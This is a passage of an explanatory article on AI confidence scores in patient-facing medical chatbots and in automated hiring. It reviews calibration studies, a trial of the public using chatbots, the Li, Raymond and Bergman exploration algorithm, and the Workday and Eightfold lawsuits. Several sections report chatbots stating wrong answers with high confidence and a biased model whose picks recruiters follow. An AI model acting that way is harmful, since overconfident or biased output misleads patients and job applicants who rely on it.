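Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but more overconfident. The error varied more by specialty than by model, averaging 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Patients can't adjust for this unless someone publishes the figures for each specialty.

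With only 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that always reported 90% confidence would still have had an average error of about 2.4 points by chance. The main results don't measure discrimination, so they can't show whether a low percentage from GPT-5 is a useful warning.

*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (May 2026) examined LLM answers to patients' questions about radiology. The models' certainty had almost no relation to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.124 at most. Grok presented all of its answers with the worst accuracy rating with high confidence, compared with 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two of these models are older or smaller, which may partly explain the poor result.

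Chatbots may now make fewer serious errors when answering simple questions. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* collected 110 answers from five public chatbots to patients' questions about blood vessels and surgery in late May 2026. Of these, 107 got the maximum score for agreement with medical guidelines. But the answers were hard to read and verify, and according to the study, its scoring was too coarse to establish that they were safe.

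### Keeping several diagnoses open

A single percentage can also hide possibilities that the chatbot has dropped. Doctors start with a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and narrow it down as results arrive. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, April 2026) tested how well 21 models do this, using 29 written cases from a public medical manual and revealing each case in stages.

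The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-4.5, Claude 4.5 Opus and two Gemini 3.0 models ranked highest overall, but the newest versions were still weak at differential diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle on one answer too early.

The 80% failure rate makes the models look worse than they were, because any missing or extra diagnosis counted as a failure. A model that judged each of ten listed conditions correctly 85% of the time would get all ten right on only about 20% of questions. In the researchers' statistical analysis, which used the proportion of correct answers, the models scored about 21 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis, which is still a large gap. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings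 off, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison.

The study shows that a patient would need confidence scores for dangerous but unlikely conditions as well as for the most likely diagnosis, although it didn't measure such scores. For a man with chest pain, "muscle strain, 80%" is less useful than a list that includes "heart attack, 5%", because the 5% chance of a heart attack is the reason to go to hospital.

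### What readers take from the wording

Without a score, people judge a chatbot's confidence from its language. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token probabilities, which participants never saw.

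People overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations and were worse than the models' probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident but did not make the answers more accurate. Written explanations had also misled members of the public judging moles.

The choice of questions may have inflated this overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right. A participant who expected a chatbot to be as accurate as usual would have overestimated its accuracy for that reason alone.

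In a second experiment, the explanations opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When this wording matched the model's token probability, people's estimates were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot's maker could build this matching into a product, but a patient can't get it by asking the chatbot to sound less sure. Boie and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance on a language model's answers. Less reliance is an improvement only if people still accept the right answers, and in the photograph experiment they rejected some of those too after the warning about overconfidence.

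### Members of the public making medical decisions

Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios, chose what to do on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups could each use one chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

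| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. Even on their own, the models were weak at choosing what to do, so people who followed them would still have made many wrong decisions.

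In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information. Two people sent very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The chatbots suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants did hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random, since 39% of the conditions they finally named were correct. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

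These models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions or give more consistent advice. But high scores on exam questions did not predict how well people did when using a model, so better exam results alone are weak evidence that a model will help patients make better decisions.

### Whether a displayed score would help

Nobody in that trial saw a confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from a study of 23 experienced trivia players in teams. Each team answered a question, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The scores predicted only weakly whether a team would change its answer. In video recordings, teams cited agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of their revisions and confidence scores in 2.2%. Choices based on scores were right 52.3% of the time,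 although this probably reflects only a few dozen decisions.

The players had good reason to pay little attention to the confidence scores, because choosing by them when people and AI disagreed worked about as well as chance. The 16 AI systems came from different developers and used the scale differently. In one example, one system gave a wrong answer a score of 93% while another gave the right answer 87%. A patient comparing percentages from two chatbots would have the same problem. The experiment is therefore evidence that people make little use of poor scores, but it doesn't show whether patients would make better use of good ones, as physicians may have done with the traffic light in the randomised trial.

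Bean and colleagues' figures give a rough limit on how much even a perfect confidence score could help. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but they did so in about 69% of conversations with participants. A score can't recover those 26 points, because the relevant condition never appeared in the conversation. Participants then named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases. A score next to each suggestion could reduce this second loss of at least 34 points if it reliably marked the right suggestion and people followed it.

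Some patients would have trouble understanding the number itself. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (Sivaprasad and Reiter, 2024) describes feedback on an online tool that predicts the chance of a baby after fertility treatment. The tool gives a percentage and explains it as a number of couples out of 100. Even so, 24% of the 37 patients who gave feedback said they did not understand their results. The most common question was whether the prediction still applied to someone with a condition that the tool hadn't asked about.

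A chatbot could respond to uncertainty by asking for the missing facts, which a static score can't do. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework by Maximin Lange and colleagues that makes models hedge more and seek more context. With it, one model's rate of asking a suitable clarifying question rose from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. Xu told Columbia University that a health chatbot should also be able to tell users plainly not to rely on an answer. For the man at home, being asked "Does it hurt when you breathe in?" and then told "I can't rule out something serious, so see a doctor today" would probably be more useful than seeing "70%". But Lange's team designed BODHI for conversations with clinicians and has tested it only on written cases. It still needs a trial with patients, who may not answer the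 extra questions fully.

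## Confidence scores in hiring

Zewe's other example is the filtering of job applications, where the non-expert who reads the score is a recruiter and the applicant usually never sees it. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites a 2021 survey of employers in the US, the UK and Germany in which 94% of respondents used automated tools to filter or rank candidates. Firms mostly use prediction tools to choose whom to interview and rarely let algorithms make the final decision.

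### What a candidate score measures

Eightfold AI sells a system that companies such as Microsoft and PayPal use to rank applicants. Jacobs writes in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that the system assembles a "talent profile" covering an applicant's education, traits such as teamwork, and likely future jobs, then condenses it into a number or a category. The company says its models draw on more than a billion professional profiles.

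TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* calls Eightfold AI's score a "match score", which predicts how well an applicant fits a particular job. Two applicants suing the company call it a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). Although "likelihood of success" sounds like a probability, a 4 out of 5 means an 80% chance of success only if someone has defined success and found that about 80 of every 100 people with a 4 achieved it. Physicians have the same difficulty interpreting scores from X-ray software that grades findings from 1 to 10.

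Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, also describes its tools as measuring how closely applicants match a job. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's court filings, which describe one feature that compares a résumé with a job posting and another that measures how well an application fits a vacancy. Applicants who match closely may also do the job well, but an applicant could match closely because she copied the wording of the advertisement.

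Other systems learn from an employer's past decisions. One of the models in *Hiring as Exploration* estimates the chance that an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The score is a probability that the firm can check, but it partly predicts the firm's own behaviour. Suppose interviewers have made offers to 30% of white applicants and 15% of equally able Black applicants. A model that gives the two groups scores of 30% and 15% is perfectly calibrated, even when each group is checked separately, but it passes the interviewers' bias on to the next applicants.

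### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs. The employer hires the 100 with the highest scores, all close to 80%, and 80 of them do well. The score therefore looks calibrated at 80%. The employer never sees how the other 900 would have done, so it can't tell whether a score of 20% was right, or whether the system should have ranked some of those applicants at the top.

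The number of rejected applicants who would have done well could be anything from 0 to 900. Here are three possibilities:

| Rejected applicants who would have done well | Suitable applicants in total | Share of suitable applicants hired | Expected successes from 100 random hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 900 | 170 | 47% | 17 |
| 450 of 900 | 530 | 15% | 53 |
| 720 of 900 | 800 | 10% | 80 |

The system is very useful in the first row and no better than choosing at random in the last. The employer's records are identical in all three rows, and a salesperson could truthfully quote an 80% success rate in each.

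The 80% success rate may not be due to the score alone. If the employer interviews the 300 highest scorers and hires the 100 who interview best, the rate also reflects the interviewers' skill, and there is no outcome data for the 200 people they turned down either.

Hospitals have a milder version of this problem. When an X-ray tool finds nothing, a physician can still order a CT scan, and a patient who gets worse may come back. A rejected applicant goes to work somewhere else, and her success there would not show how she would have done in this job.

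An employer could fill part of the gap by interviewing a random sample of low scorers. If it interviewed 30 of the 900 and found nobody suitable, probably fewer than 10% of the 900 would be suitable, since at 10% this result would occur only about 4% of the time. But 10% of 900 is 90 people, almost as many as the employer hired. The employer would also learn only what the interviewers thought of these people, not how well they would have done the job.

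### What counts as a good hire

No test can settle whether someone was a good hire the way a CT scan can settle whether a patient has an effusion. Suppose software gives each of 100 hires a confidence score of 80%. After a year, 80 of them are still there, but their managers rate only 60 as good. The scores are calibrated as predictions of who stays, but overconfident by 20 points as predictions of who gets a good rating. Hospitals can also disagree about definitions, as they do for sepsis, but an employer can choose whichever measure makes its software look best.

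Ratings also reflect the opinions of the people who give them. Li and colleagues cite research by Benson and others which found that managers wrongly rated women as having less potential than men. If an employer checked its scores against such ratings, a system that marked women down would look more accurate than one that treated them fairly. A manager who has seen a new employee's score may also rate her accordingly, which would make the score seem right.

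### When low confidence counts against an applicant

Suppose a model estimates that two applicants each have a 30% chance of getting an offer if interviewed. The estimate for the first rests on 100 similar applicants. The second changed careers and trained abroad, and the model has data on only four people like her. By the standard-error formula for a percentage, the first estimate is uncertain by about 5 points and the second by about 23. An employer can rank the two in different ways:

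| Ranking rule | Applicant with 100 similar cases | Applicant with 4 similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 30% | 30% |
| Estimate minus one standard error | 25% | 7% |
| Estimate plus one standard error | 35% | 53% |

Under the second rule, the unusual applicant drops far behind even though nothing suggests she is a worse candidate. An employer can adopt this rule unintentionally, for example by filtering out everyone whose score the software marks "low confidence". In a hospital with a referral system, the same label would send the case to a doctor for review.

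Many models disadvantage unusual applicants even without such a filter, because they pull estimates based on little data towards the average. If only one applicant in ten gets an interview, applicants with average scores are rejected.

The rejections then deprive the model of data about similar applicants. If the employer never interviews the career changer, the model still has only four similar cases when the next one applies. By contrast, a radiology tool that performs poorly on one kind of patient still receives those patients' X-rays and, in many cases, their diagnoses.

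### Interviewing people because the model is unsure

The third ranking rule is close to the one Li and colleagues tested on applications for consulting, financial analysis and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. They compared the firm's recruiters with two algorithms that chose whom to interview.

The first algorithm was a supervised model, a form of logistic regression that drops weak predictors. It ranked applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. The second, called an upper confidence bound algorithm, ranked them by the most optimistic estimate the data allowed, so if two applicants had the same estimated chance, the one with the less certain estimate ranked higher. MIT Sloan describes this as an "exploration bonus" for the applicants the firm knows least about, who may have an unusual education, work history or demographic background. After each round, the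 researchers added the outcomes of the chosen applicants to the data and updated both algorithms.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share of those chosen whom the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Upper confidence bound | 24.3% | 27% |

The algorithm that rewarded uncertainty led to five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the supervised model, but 17 more than the recruiters. Both algorithms chose more women than the recruiters. The supervised model ignored uncertainty without penalising it, and this alone halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants selected.

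Even without data on applicants' race, ethnicity or gender, the algorithm that rewards uncertainty selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. The main difference from the version with full information was that it selected more Asian and fewer white applicants.

The hiring figures for the algorithms are estimates, because neither algorithm decided who got an interview. Many of the applicants they preferred were never interviewed, so their outcomes are unknown, like those of the 900 rejected applicants in the example. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

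Among the applicants the firm had interviewed, those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to be hired. The recruiters' preferences had almost no relation to who was hired, and the applicants they preferred were slightly less likely to be hired.

Then they used interviewed applicants to stand in for similar applicants who were not interviewed. If the firm had interviewed one in five people with a certain kind of résumé, each interviewed person counted five times. This gave the figures of 32% and 27%. The method fails if recruiters chose people for good reasons missing from the data, but the recruiters had seen largely the same résumé information as the algorithms and had not met the applicants.

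To test that assumption, they used the firm's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. If screeners could spot hidden talent, the few applicants whom strict screeners let through should have done better than the many whom lenient screeners let through, but they did no better.

The results of all three methods agree in direction, so the finding is fairly convincing for this firm. But the outcome measured is whether the firm hired someone, so it reflects any mistakes the interviewers made. Performance ratings and promotions were available for only a small subset of those hired. In that group, the algorithms' scores appeared more closely related to later performance than scores from a model trained to copy the recruiters.

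The software also applied the uncertainty itself, so the comparison does not show whether a recruiter who read "30%, very uncertain" would invite that applicant. Li and colleagues mention a study of hiring for software jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé, which leaves little time to think about what an uncertain estimate means.

### Recruiters with good and bad recommendations

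Dell'Acqua studied how the quality of an AI system affects its users' attention in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm. The recruiters had to judge applicants by their mathematical ability, according to an account quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). The data came from an international test of adult skills, so there was a right answer for every applicant, including those a recruiter would have rejected.

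Recruiters with the better AI did worse than recruiters with the weaker one, according to Big Think. They spent less time on each résumé, followed the AI's recommendations blindly and did not improve over time. Those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and got better at working with it. Dell'Acqua argues that this happened because a very good system gives people little reason to make an effort.

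An invented example shows how this can happen. One system is right about 85 of 100 applicants, and the recruiter accepts all its recommendations, so she is also right about 85. Another system is right about 75, but its user checks the recommendations, corrects 15 of the 25 errors and changes 3 right answers to wrong ones, so she is right about 87. The weaker system leads to better decisions only because its user catches more than half of its errors, which is hard to do in 31 seconds per résumé. An employer would gain more by keeping the better system and getting recruiters to check the recommendations most likely to be wrong. A confidence score that separated right recommendations from wrong ones well could identify which to check.

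In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose candidates for 16 occupations using recommendations from simulated AI models deliberately biased toward applicants of a particular race. Names and affinity group memberships on the résumés indicated whether a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the researchers controlled the quality of the résumés.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its preferences, whichever group it favoured. When it was severely biased, they chose its preferred candidates about 90% of the time. The same article cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. In an article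 for Brookings, the researchers argue that such review is not a sufficient safeguard because people can't adequately identify and correct the bias.

The controlled résumés make the bias easy to measure, but they may exaggerate how readily people follow the AI. Someone choosing between two equally good candidates loses nothing by taking its suggestion, and might resist more if it recommended a clearly weaker one. Still, many real shortlists contain several people of similar quality, and a small bias in the same direction would add up over many decisions.

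Neither study's abstract mentions a confidence score for individual candidates, so both are best read as evidence about recommendations without scores. A score probably would not have exposed the bias in the second experiment, because a model that has learnt to favour white applicants can give its biased recommendations scores as high as its fair ones.

### Workday and Eightfold in court

As of mid-November 2026, no court appears to have found that Workday's or Eightfold's software discriminated against anyone, or that either company broke the law.

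Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. He alleges companies using its tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). He and the other plaintiffs claim the software puts applicants at a disadvantage because of race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its technology considers only job qualifications, that it tests its products for bias, and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

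The plaintiffs rely on the theory of disparate impact. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that they only have to prove that the tools led to significantly worse outcomes for a protected group, not that anyone intended to discriminate. The federal government has turned against this theory, but private plaintiffs still use it. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes a June 2026 memo arguing that enforcing the theory contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

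Judge Rita Lin has so far ruled on which claims can go ahead and who can join them. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026, she let most of the newer claims proceed, including claims under California law from people who live outside the state. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, one surviving claim is that the software filters people by indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history, which could affect applicants with disabilities or illnesses.

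In September, the plaintiffs asked to bring the case on behalf of what could be millions of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. She plans to hear arguments on the wider class in March 2027. Workday argues, among other things, that the plaintiffs have not shown that its tools evaluated most of the applications in question. Applicants often can't tell whether a score existed, so they can't question it.

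Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in California in January 2026 over applicants' access to their scores. They allege that the company secretly compiles reports on applicants and that its scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks. If the scores are consumer reports, an employer would have to give an applicant a copy of her report and a chance to respond before rejecting her because of it.

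Eightfold disputes the allegations and told Reuters that it uses only information from candidates and employers. TechTarget argues that the law shouldn't apply because Eightfold supplies software and does not sell reports. Eightfold's request to dismiss the case has been ready for a decision since July, and the court had made no findings when Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* described the case. A victory for the plaintiffs would let applicants correct errors in the information behind a score, but it would not require the score to predict anything.

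### Rules for employers

Since 2023, employers in New York City that use automated hiring systems have had to carry out an annual bias audit and notify candidates, according to Assodigitale's *Assunzioni automatizzate, nuova causa contro il software Eightfold AI* (2026). The audit compares results across groups of applicants. A system that gave everyone a random score would probably pass, because it would treat all groups alike.

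Regulations from California's Civil Rights Council took effect in October 2025. They apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the data from those systems for four years. That is long enough to compare hired applicants' scores with their job performance, but employers will still have no outcomes for the applicants they rejected. A separate bill, SB 947, was awaiting the governor's signature when Mills wrote about it. It would stop employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers, but does not cover hiring.

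The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including disclosure of their accuracy, were postponed and will apply to hiring from 2 December 2027.
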